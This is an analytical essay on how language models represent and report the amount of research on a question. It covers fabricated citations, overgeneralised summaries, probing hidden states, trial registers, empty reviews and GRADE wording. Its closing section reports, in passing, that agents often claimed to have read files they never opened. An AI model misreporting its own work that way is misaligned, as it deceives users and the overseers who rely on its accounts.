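When a model has little information about a topic, it may borrow from a related, well-studied one, as Gemini 3 Pro seems to have done in its answer about the DASH diet. Some invented references also look like distorted versions of real ones. In Naser's test, about 37% of GPT-5-mini's failed references were "distant chimeras", which only loosely resemble any real paper, compared with 1 to 3% for most of the other models.

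Borrowing is more likely to mislead if the model has mainly memorized famous work. Algaba and colleagues gave GPT-4o the title, authors and abstract of each of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest as many references as the paper had. About 43% of its suggestions matched a real publication. Roughly 90% of those matches were among the 10% most cited works of their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share in the papers' own reference lists.

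A garbled reference to an obscure paper would fail the match, which could make the matched references look more famous. Algaba and colleagues partly allowed for this by comparing the matched references with only the most cited references in each paper's real list, and the gap remained. But GPT-4o answered from memory, so the result may not apply to models that search.

A bias toward famous papers can also hide disagreement. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, studied 1,746 papers from language technology conferences. The works that researchers cited as a contrast averaged about 322 citations, compared with 583 for those they cited in support, and were also more recent. A model that favors old and famous papers will therefore tend to miss the ones researchers cite when they disagree.

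### From one trial to "the treatment works"

A real study can also give a false impression of consensus if a summary omits its limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They called a conclusion generalised if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category without a quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective"
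- reported a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

One trial had found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people who were receiving either standard treatment or no other treatment. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. A reader can't tell from that sentence how many trials support the claim.

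Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts in the test contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained one, both when the model was simply asked for a summary and when it was also told to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
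| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made things worse for every model here except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may partly explain the broad claims, since raters may prefer confident answers that apply widely. But their test didn't examine training and can't show why Claude differed.

Models also generalised more than professional writers. Peters and Chin-Yee compared three models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models (odds ratio 4.85, interval 3.06 to 7.70).

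Some of the changes that count as errors here are slight. One study had found that coffee "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and a summary said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The present tense turns the study's result into a general claim, though many readers would take the two sentences the same way. A broader claim may also be true, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge. They compared summaries with the original text and didn't judge whether the evidence would have justified a broader claim. It often would for a much-studied drug, but when a drug has had only one trial, the same change of wording makes inconclusive evidence look like fact.

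Newer models also seem to read such sentences as strong claims. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people research conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", along with past-tense and hedged versions, and collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Laypeople rated the unhedged claims as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. Ratings on a five-point scale don't show how a model will word its own summaries. But if a model rates "statins reduce" as a strong and general claim, it is harder to excuse that wording in its summary of one small trial.

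### Ten answers are not ten witnesses

Getting the same reply from a model five times may provide no more evidence than getting it once. Suppose a model answers "it works" for 80% of treatments that work and 40% of those that don't. One such answer doubles the odds that a treatment works, raising a 30% prior to 46%. Five independent answers would raise it to 93%. But five answers from one model come from the same training, and if they repeat because they draw on the same few pages each time, the probability stays at 46%. For treatment C, the model has no trial result to draw on, so even the first answer may provide almost no evidence.

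Repetition is useful for the narrower task of checking whether a reference is real. Titles that one of Naser's models gave in only one of three runs matched a real publication 29% of the time, compared with 89% for titles it gave in two or three runs. Agreement between models was an even better guide. Titles that only one model gave matched 17% of the time, and those that three or more gave matched 96% of the time. This is because models tend to make up different titles but reproduce the same real ones.

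The same check is less helpful for a neglected topic. Models are most likely to agree on well-known papers, so a filter that keeps only shared titles will discard obscure papers along with invented ones. Even when a reference is real, the paper may not support the claim, as with the near-match claims about conference questions.

Asking models from different companies doesn't make their answers independent either. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write short texts about a single machine learning technique. Each prompt offered 30 papers drawn at random from 120, and the model could cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers replaced the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts.

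The models still favoured the same papers. The 12 most cited received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with 16% if the choices had been random. One shared set of preferences explained about 70% of the variation in what the models chose, and models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same one. Even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration. Each model left between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers uncited, although every paper had appeared in about 30 prompts. If one of those uncited papers were the only one to contradict a popular view, another company's model might well omit it too.

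Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no detectable shared preference. But one of them completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. The test also covered only one topic, and choosing which papers to cite is different from judging their findings. Still, the test shows that models can share a bias even when nothing on the page indicates which papers are famous.

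### When a settled question sounds disputed

The opposite error is false balance, which means presenting a settled matter as disputed. For example, treatment D clearly works, so an answer that gave one small null result the same weight as the large trials would be falsely balanced.

Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They removed citation sentences from conference papers and had six models, including GPT-5.1, write replacements using the sentences before and after. Another model then classified each original and replacement as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it. When the original contrasted with the cited work, the replacement supported it in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases, depending on the model. The reverse change occurred in only 3.6% to 7.6% of cases.

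The models therefore removed disagreement several times more often than they added it. Part of this may be guesswork, since the neighbouring sentences don't always signal a contrast. A "contrast" in these papers is also often an older method that the new one outperforms, rather than a scientific dispute. Peters and Chin-Yee found a similar imbalance in summaries. Depending on the model and prompt, the newer models narrowed a conclusion in 0 to 7% of cases and broadened one in 8 to 73%.

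Medical questions give a more direct comparison, though "no evidence" isn't quite the same as "experts disagree". In Wang and Chen's test, GPT-5 wrongly answered "no evidence" to about 12% of the questions on which Cochrane reviewers had reached a conclusion. It gave a definite "yes" or "no" to 63% of the questions on which the reviewers had found too little evidence. There were still more wrong "no evidence" answers in total, because the reviewers had reached a conclusion on most of the questions. At the same rates, definite answers to open questions would outnumber wrong "no evidence" answers in any field where more than about one question in six is still open.

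## Do models carry an internal signal of how much has been published?

The tests so far judged models by what they wrote. A model's internal calculations may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers, and researchers have tools for reading some of it. If those tools could reveal how much has been published on a question, software could add a warning whenever a model writes "studies show" about treatment C.

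Such a reading could easily reflect how familiar the model is with a topic rather than how much has been published on the question. A French report on fonio may have left no trace in a model, so the question it studied would look unstudied. Conversely, a model trained in 2017 would have processed a great deal of text about the HIV drug dolutegravir but almost none about its safety around conception. Its familiarity with the drug would have suggested far more evidence on that safety question than there was.

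A model's memory is still informative on topics it covers well. If the model can name most trials of heart drugs but none of C, then C has probably not had a large trial. If it can name few trials of any scabies treatment, its failure to name a trial of one in particular means little. This is Goldberg's coverage condition again, with the model's memory in place of the newspapers. A useful warning therefore requires measuring both whether the model can recall a study of the question and how well it recalls the surrounding literature.

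### How a probe works

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises that list in each of its layers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from these numbers. The usual kind is logistic regression, which for this purpose would be

P(studied) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in it, and b is a constant. Researchers run the model on questions whose status they know, store the hidden states, and adjust w and b, without changing the model, until the formula fits the known labels as closely as possible. They then test the probe on questions not used in the fitting, because with thousands of weights it could fit a few hundred labels by chance.

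The common score for a probe is AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It has a simpler meaning:

AUC = P(a studied question scores higher than an open one) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

Suppose two studied questions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two open ones score 0.5 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a studied question with an open one, and the studied question scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a probe that gave every open question 0.90 and every studied one 0.91 would have a perfect AUC, but its scores would be useless as probabilities.

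A high AUC shows that the hidden state contains information that correlates with the label. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes, or that the information represents what the label describes. If the studied questions in a test contained more common words, a probe could score well by detecting word frequency.

### What a model remembers

The clearest internal signals found so far concern memory. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only for known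 entities and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, an unknown-entity feature responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while a known-entity feature responded to the real titles.

These features also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the 2B model, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9B model.

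In one of their checks, the "unknown" features were more active for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The songs were real, so the features don't signal what exists in the world. The models had probably never encountered these songs, just as a model has never encountered a trial published last month.

Another feature, in an earlier Gemma model, predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. It responded most strongly to passages about facts that are undisclosed or not yet established, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". This hints that models may represent a fact being unknown and their own upcoming mistakes together, which would make the two harder to separate.

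Memory signals also miss an important kind of error, in which the model relies on a misleading association. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided wrong answers by whether they depended strongly on the name in the question. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland, an answer that depends little on her name. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often appear together. In LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, probes separated the first kind of error from correct answers with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUCs for the second kind were only 0.58 to 0.69.

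Views of the subject's Wikipedia page did almost as well on the first kind of error, with an AUC of 0.87, but no better than chance on the second. Those probes may therefore be largely measuring how famous the subject is. Errors of the second kind made up about 29% of wrong answers about famous subjects, compared with about 1% for the least viewed. Gemini 3 Pro's overconfident claim about the DASH diet resembles the second kind, so a memory signal might not flag such a claim.

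Counting words in the training text is a more direct way to measure fame. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) predicts these counts from a model's internal representations, including how often two terms such as "John Lennon" and "The Beatles" occur together. These predictions come closest to measuring how much has been published, but the counts include text of every kind. A herbal remedy that thousands of shops advertise for migraine may appear next to "migraine" as often as a drug with fifty trials.

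### What a model doesn't say

Models sometimes have the right answer in a usable form and still write a wrong one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to trivia questions. A probe on the last token of the reply detected errors with an AUC of 0.71, while a probe on the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, reached 0.85. They then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. For some kinds of question that the model usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

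Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the gap on about 1,700 questions with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, they collected up to 1,000 different answers and calculated

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

K was on average 40% higher when a probe scored the answers than with the best method based on the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, apparently because BMW has an engine called the B58, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

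A model can therefore remember a study and still leave it out of its answer. This may be why GPT-5 didn't mention Alon's paper, which GPT-5 Pro cited in a fresh session. But all these trivia questions have an answer that somebody wrote down. Treatment C has no study for the model to recall, and a low score for every candidate could mean either that no study exists or that the model never learned of it.

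Probes trained on trivia may not work on research questions. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten sets of questions and tested each probe on the other sets. When the training and test sets needed different skills, the probes rarely did better than the model's own output probabilities.

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate a model's ignorance from uncertainty that more knowledge wouldn't remove. They trained probes on small models to predict where a much larger model would be more confident about the next token. If the larger model was confident, they took this to mean that the small one lacked knowledge. The probes worked, even on kinds of text they weren't trained on. But this method uses the larger model as a stand-in for the truth, so an obscure trial that neither model has learned about would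 count as unknowable.

Two papers study the model's own memory and errors. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) finds that the internal signal of a correct answer depends mainly on the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on the model's own answer when it doesn't. *HalluSAE* (2026) links individual features to types of error, such as shifted numbers and confused names. Tayebi Arasteh comes closer to the research literature by reading the strength of clinical evidence from models' representations, but that test reveals little about questions with no trials.

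### Predicting reviewers' novelty grades

The probe that comes closest to detecting whether a research question is unstudied or settled predicts how novel reviewers found an idea. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) gives a model a research idea and the abstracts of related papers, and the model reasons about the idea without giving a score. A probe then reads the last layer's hidden state at the end of the reasoning and predicts a grade from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The software inserts a description of that grade into the model's text, and the model continues by explaining the grade.

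The grades come from RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2022 and 2023. *Is this Idea Novel?*, which introduced the benchmark, averaged the reviewers' scores for technical and empirical "novelty and significance", sorted the averages into five grades, and kept only papers on which the reviewers roughly agreed. Because significance is part of the grade, a paper that answers an unstudied but minor question could get a 2.

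The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five grades, multiplied by 100. With the probe, the nine open models scored between 20.0 and 25.2, on average 22% better than the best alternative for each model. Six commercial models that wrote down a grade scored between 15.1 and 17.1, largely because they almost never got a 1 or a 5 right.

Guessing grades at random, each as often as it occurs, would give a macro-F1 of about 20, which is the bottom of the probe's range. Each grade's precision, recall and F1 would all be about equal to its share of the ideas, and the five shares average 20%.

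The probe's grades differed from the reviewers' by 1.0 to 1.1 on average, compared with 1.2 for this kind of guessing and 0.9 for giving every idea a 3. Schopf and colleagues prefer macro-F1 because, as they reasonably object, average distance favors grades near the middle. But the probe's advantage over guessing is small on both measures.

They also probed the models at other points. Averaged over the nine models, the score was 20.0 at the first token of the reasoning and 22.3 at the last. They conclude that the judgement forms during the reasoning. That may be right, but the scores in between rise and fall irregularly, and the test set has only 15 ideas graded 1. The results supporting the use of the last token come from the same test ideas as the final scores, which may inflate those scores slightly.

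Zyskind reached the same range without looking inside any model. The method averages nine estimates based on written answers from six current systems, then uses 215 graded examples to learn where to draw the lines between grades. It scored 24.3. Hidden states did better when Zyskind used the written answers of a single model from the original study:

| Model | Written answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
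| Gemma 3 27B | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.7 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 21.0 | 21.1 |

For the first two models, the probe's score is above the 95% interval for the written answers. For the other two, the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison may also favour the probe, since RINoBench has 1,104 training ideas and Zyskind used 215.

### Novelty grades don't show whether a question is studied

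Even a perfect prediction of reviewers' grades might not show whether anyone has studied a question. Zyskind tested this with the 40 studied ladder questions and an open version of each. Both versions came with the same papers on the topic, excluding the one that answered the studied question. Six systems gave each question a novelty grade and, separately, a probability that someone had studied it. The probabilities separated studied from open questions with an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.52 for the novelty grades, which is close to guessing.

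Part of this difference comes from the instructions. Think-Probe-Respond's prompts call for a comparison with the supplied papers, which gave little reason to grade the two versions differently. When asked for a probability, the models were free to use their memory.

Memory alone could also produce a score of 0.84. GPT-6-Astra recalled the missing paper for 65% of the studied questions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 70%. Suppose a model ranked every question whose paper it recalled above all the open ones and ordered the rest at random. Its AUC would be 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.83, at Astra's recall rate and 0.85 at Sonnet's. The real systems didn't follow this rule exactly, but the result gives no reason to think that they carry any further signal of what has been studied.

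### When the model recognises the paper

A more serious problem with RINoBench is that its ideas come from papers that have been public for years. Zyskind gave models 150 of the ideas, 30 for each grade, and asked them to name a work that had carried out each one. The models had no search or supplied papers. The six current systems appeared to recognise 72% of the ideas that reviewers had graded 5 and 33% of those graded 1. Highly rated papers probably attract more discussion, so models have more text about them to learn from.

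A probe trained on these grades could therefore learn to detect familiarity. For a yes-or-no flag, AUC is the average of the share of positives it flags and the share of negatives it doesn't flag. Recognition alone, without any judgement of the idea, would separate grade 5 from grade 1 with an AUC of (0.72 + 0.67)/2, or about 0.70. Anyone who took a high novelty grade as a sign that a question is open would then be wrong most often about famous published work.

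Two findings suggest that the effect may be limited. The systems' written grades ranked ideas about equally well whether or not they recognised the paper, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.68 for separating grades 4 and 5 from grades 1 and 2. Recognition was also less common in four of the models that Schopf and colleagues had probed, at 3% to 29%. But the check requires a model to write down a title, and Gekhman and colleagues showed that hidden states can hold answers a model never produces, so familiarity could be more common in those models than the check indicates. Removing the recognised ideas might therefore not rule out an effect of familiarity.

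### A test that could separate the signals

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no test in which models estimate how many studies exist on a question, but a single search could have missed one. Such a test would be fairly easy to build, and it could compare the models' written estimates with probe results.

A test for this signal would use pairs of questions whose terms are equally common in the training text, both separately and together, but which differ in how often researchers have studied them. For example, two remedies might appear equally often alongside "migraine", one in reports of twelve trials and the other only in advertisements. Testers would need a model with public training text, such as OLMo, so that they could count the terms. Cochrane reviews could supply the numbers of studies. Empty reviews, which found no eligible studies, could supply the questions with zero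 studies, but testers would first have to search for studies that the reviewers' entry criteria had excluded.

A third group would contain questions first studied after the model's training ended. The table shows the score a probe should give each group, depending on what the probe measures.

| Question | Reads how common the terms are | Reads memory of studies | Reads the true number of studies |
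|---|---|---|---|
| Several studies in the training text | High | High | High |
| No studies, equally common terms | High | Low | Low |
| First study published after training | High | Low | High |

A model's training can't include studies published after it ended, so a closed-book answer can't fully reach the ideal in the last column. A probe could still do better than chance in the last row if the model had learned which questions researchers tend to study, which would amount to an estimate of s, the probability that anyone has tested a treatment. Public registers list many trials years in advance, so testers should leave out questions whose future study was already registered when training ended.

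A test with about 200 pairs would have about an 80% chance of detecting a modest signal, such as the studied question scoring higher in 60% of pairs rather than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The probe should also have to beat the model's written estimate of the number of studies, since otherwise there would be no need to look inside the model. Because probes transfer poorly between tasks, testers should train them on some fields and test them on others, for example by training on heart disease and testing on crops such as fonio.

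## What helps an answer show whether anyone has looked?

A probe can at best recover information already in the model. Other methods add outside information by checking a claim against documents or consulting public records of research. Better wording adds no information, but it can keep readers from missing what the answer contains.

### Checking a claim part by part

An answer can look well supported when the evidence covers only part of the question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a method for finding the part that lacks support.

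A language model first splits the claim into conditions and marks the essential ones as critical. "Treatment B prevents heart attacks in older women" might become three conditions: a study included older women, it measured heart attacks, and fewer treated women had one. A smaller model then compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence and estimates how likely the sentence is to support the condition and how likely it is to contradict it. The software keeps the highest estimate of each kind. If the evidence contradicts any critical condition, the verdict is "refutes". If it supports all of them, the verdict is "supports". Otherwise, the verdict is "not enough information".

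The software then decides whether to give the verdict at all. It calculates

confidence = largest value of |support − contradiction| among the critical conditions

and abstains if the result is below a chosen threshold.

Taking the difference between the support and contradiction scores hides whether evidence is missing or conflicting. Both scores might be 0.05 if no sentence bears on a condition, or 0.90 if good studies disagree. The difference is zero either way, as Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge, so a reader who sees an abstention can't tell whether nobody has tested the treatment, as with treatment C, or large trials conflict, as with treatment E. Reporting the two scores separately would be a simple improvement.

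The method was tested on two sets of questions, with six language models taking turns splitting the claims. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, about 60% of verdicts were wrong when the system answered everything. When it left a fifth of the claims unanswered, about 51% of the remaining verdicts were wrong. For every 100 claims, that means roughly 20 fewer errors and almost no loss of correct answers. But a version that ignored the evidence and always answered "not enough information" scored 100%, so that must have been the right answer to every claim. The full method therefore found support or contradiction that wasn't there in about 60% of cases when it answered everything, and the test can't show how well it handles settled claims.

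On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with an abstract for each, abstaining on the 10% or 20% of questions where the system was least confident slightly raised the error rate with all six models. Error rates ranged from 44% to 65% when the system answered everything. According to the paper, abstaining often halves the error rate, which could only be true if the system left many more questions unanswered.

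Splitting the questions also made the PubMedQA answers less accurate. With GPT-5.2, accuracy was 35% when the model split each question and 55% when the software checked it whole. Splitting can still show which part of a question lacks evidence. In the MedEvidence question about cognitive training, for example, it could have shown that none of the supplied studies measured quality of life, but not that no such study exists elsewhere.

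### Public records of research

A trial register lists studies around the time they start, so it can reveal a trial that never reached a journal. In *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025) looked for 347 trials about eight and a half years after ethics committees in Switzerland, the UK, Germany and Canada had approved them in 2016. They couldn't find 98 of the trials (28%) in a journal, but 80 of those were in a register. The other 18 (5.2% of the total) were in neither.

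Suppose a doctor thinks there is an even chance that someone has run a trial of treatment C. If such a trial would be as easy to find as these were, finding nothing in the journals lowers the chance to 22%, and finding nothing in the registers either lowers it to 5%. A real search would probably miss more trials, because Speich and colleagues knew each trial's title and the doctor knows only the name of the treatment. Company-sponsored trials were also easier to find, with only 2% missing from both places, compared with 8% of the others.

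Registers are less complete for other kinds of research. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the main American register held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, but US law doesn't require researchers to register observational studies or trials of behavioural treatments. Many older trials are also missing because leading medical journals only began requiring registration in 2005.

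A register can also help explain why a trial has no published result, which may often be that it never collected enough data to answer its question. Of the 49 trials that stopped because they recruited too few patients, 19 did not make their results public. All 12 that stopped for futility, meaning that they seemed unlikely to show a benefit, did. The earlier calculations counted a missing result against a treatment because it might be null. That could still be the case for completed trials, since Speich and colleagues didn't compare those by whether their results were favourable.

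Empty reviews, whose authors searched and found no eligible study, are little known but not rare. Jones (2022), in *Empty review evaluation*, counted 495 (7.6%) among 6,488 new and updated Cochrane reviews from August 2010 to August 2021. The appendix lists them all by title, including one on acupuncture for mumps in children.

Anyone who used that list to test models would need to check each title, because "no eligible study" often doesn't mean "no study". *Empty Reviews* (Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues, 2012) examined an earlier set of 376 empty reviews and found that they listed an average of 9.6 excluded studies each. Only 88 of them (23%) listed no excluded, ongoing or unassessed studies. A review can be empty because the field is new, because the question is very narrow, or because the reviewers accept only certain kinds of study. *Outcome choice and definition in systematic reviews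 leads to few eligible studies* found that 20% of a set of eye reviews were empty, and suggests that some of those topics may have only observational studies. Age is another problem, since about half of the 376 reviews had not been updated in more than two years.

Software may also find an empty review without recognising it as one. Moreal, Magro and colleagues found 15 empty reviews in nursing, only five of which had "empty" in the title (*Publication Dynamics Where Evidence Is Missing*, 2026). They recommend explicit keywords and a dedicated register, which would help search agents as much as people.

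An evidence and gap map is a grid that covers a whole field instead of one question. Its rows are usually treatments or programmes, its columns are outcomes, and each cell shows the studies that a systematic search found. Han's table of 12 papers had a similar layout but was not based on a systematic search. A map can separate inconclusive questions from unstudied ones, since a cell with three small studies looks different from a blank one. Blanks are least reliable in neglected fields, where a cell may be missing its only study. If the search finds 90% of relevant studies, a cell that should contain one study has a 10% chance of being blank, and a cell that should contain two has a 1% chance if the misses are independent. A full cell can also mislead, because 30 studies of school meals and anaemia might not include any test of the particular meal a funder has in mind.

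### Gaps that authors report

Researchers often write in their papers that something "remains unknown". Salem, White and colleagues (2025), in *GAPMAP*, tested whether language models can find such statements, which they call explicit gaps, as well as implicit gaps, which a reader has to infer. For example, a paper might report that a compound improves a blood marker in mice, and that the marker is a poor guide to how human patients fare. A reader can infer that the paper leaves open whether the compound helps patients, even if the authors don't say so.

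Llama 3.3 70B was the best model at finding explicit knowledge gaps in biodiversity assessments, with an F1 of 0.83. Papers about COVID-19 were harder, because their authors often implied a gap through surprising numbers instead of stating it. GPT-5 found 63.5% of the 973 gaps that annotators marked in those papers, and all seven models together found 80%.

To test whether models can infer implicit research gaps, Salem and colleagues hid the closing statement about what researchers should study next in 212 paragraphs from biomedical articles. GPT-5 inferred an acceptable version in 84% of cases when the prompt included three worked examples. The scoring was fairly generous, since another model compared each inferred gap with the hidden one and counted a match at any probability above 0.4.

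Even when a model correctly extracts a gap from a paper, later research may have closed it. When GPT-4o listed the gaps in full papers, 83% of the papers' authors who responded agreed that the gaps were real, but only 56% fully agreed that the questions were still open. A 2015 paper could correctly have called dolutegravir's safety around conception unknown, but a model that repeated this today would be wrong. If 5% of a field's open questions closed each year, about 40% of the gaps in a ten-year-old paper would have closed.

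Authors also have a reason to overstate gaps in the research, because a gap makes their own study look more necessary. "Remains unknown" can describe a question with ten inconclusive trials or one with none. A model that finds such a statement should report its date, then search for later papers on the question, starting with those that cite the paper that made it.

### Standard sentences and what readers make of them

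After reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence, they have to put that rating into words. The researchers behind GRADE recommend a fixed wording for each level of certainty, and *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of reviews, sets out these wordings.

| Certainty of evidence | Standard wording for a benefit |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment reduces the risk |
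| Moderate | The treatment probably reduces the risk |
| Low | The treatment may reduce the risk |
| Very low | The effects of the treatment are very uncertain |

Since GRADE has no rating for treatment C, an answer about it needs a different sentence, such as "we found no studies of C".

In *GRADE guidelines 26*, Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020) developed the wording through workshops with 80 people and a survey of 110. More than 60% found the statements for low, moderate and high certainty acceptable. People can accept a sentence and still misunderstand it, so comprehension needs to be tested separately.

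Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, ran two such tests, one in the United States and one in Norway. They gave 995 adults a summary of a real trial on whether wearing glasses helps prevent COVID-19. Some summaries used GRADE wording for the uncertainty, some used plainer language such as "not very confident", and some had no explicit wording about it. Half of the versions also included a margin of error.

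The correct reading was that people should be more unsure than sure about the benefit. Without a margin of error, 37% of Americans chose this reading after plain language, 33% after GRADE wording and 21% after no explicit wording. In Norway the figures were 53%, 42% and 42%. Plain language also made readers more likely to agree that not enough was known to be sure (odds ratio 2.05, interval 1.17 to 3.57). All of this improvement came from the American trial, since most Norwegians agreed regardless of the wording.

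Holst and colleagues conclude that plain language was better than no explicit wording and that GRADE wording was not. Their figures warrant a more cautious conclusion. On the question of whether enough was known, GRADE wording had an odds ratio of 1.34, with an interval from 0.79 to 2.28. That interval includes the estimate for plain language, so, as with treatment B, people have tested GRADE wording but can't yet tell whether it helps.

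Readers had more trouble with numbers. Of those who saw the margin of error, 73% misread it. Including it also removed much of the benefit of plain language, because more readers decided that the evidence was "very unsure". An answer should therefore state its conclusion in words first and give the margin of error afterwards for readers who want it. Neither trial tested a sentence about a treatment that nobody had studied.

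### Two worked answers

An answer that combines these remedies would begin with the state of the question, as Zyskind's rebuilt answers did, then describe the search, its results and what would change the conclusion. The first example is about whether isolating newborn babies prevents infections in hospital units. It draws on a Cochrane review by Hanna and colleagues that found no eligible studies, which Moreal and colleagues summarise.

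> No randomised trial seems to have tested whether keeping newborns in single rooms, or grouping infected babies together, prevents infections in neonatal units. Researchers for a 2023 Cochrane review searched four databases, two trial registers and a conference website. They found 2,044 records and read seven papers in full, but accepted none because the studies were not randomised or could not show the effect of isolation itself. Isolation may still work, and other kinds of study may offer some evidence. A trial that assigned babies or whole units to isolation at random would change this answer, and one may have started since the review.

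A live system should also search for trials newer than the review and give the date of that search. The second question is whether treating fonio seed with fungicide raises yields. The search in this answer is made up to show the format.

> Nobody seems to have tested whether treating fonio seed with fungicide raises yields. This search covered the agricultural databases AGRIS and CAB Abstracts up to 1 December 2026, in English and French, under the names "fonio", "acha" and "Digitaria exilis". None of the 140 records it returned described a test of fungicide on fonio seed, though two described tests on pearl millet. The search did not include unpublished reports from West African research stations, and crop trials have no general public register. A small trial in one of those reports would change the answer from "unstudied" to "inconclusive". Trials at several sites over several seasons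 could settle the question.

The second answer has "probably" where the first doesn't, because an unpublished crop trial is harder to rule out. The pearl millet trials give a farmer some guidance, but the answer doesn't present them as evidence about fonio.

### Length, caution and false precision

Both answers run to more than 100 words, and many people will read only the first sentence, so that sentence has to make clear on its own whether the question is unstudied or settled. An app could show the rest on request, but the details are still worth producing because readers need them to judge what the search covered.

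A system built this way may also overuse "unknown", especially if its training penalises wrong guesses. Testers can discourage this by counting it as an error when a system calls a settled question open. Before letting a system abstain, they should check that the answers it withholds are worse than the ones it gives, which was not the case on PubMedQA.

Exact figures can make a poor search look thorough. The 2,044 records in the first answer show that the reviewers screened a lot of material, but a badly worded query could return just as many. The doctor's 5% also depends on the assumption that C's trial would be as easy to find as trials from four rich countries. An answer should therefore give numbers for things someone has counted, and state the assumptions behind any probability. The counts shouldn't come from the model's own account of its work, since frontier agents' output often included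 claims to have read files the agents had never opened. Coverage certificates have the same weakness when a model fills them in. Software can instead copy the database names, search terms, dates and number of records directly from the search log.
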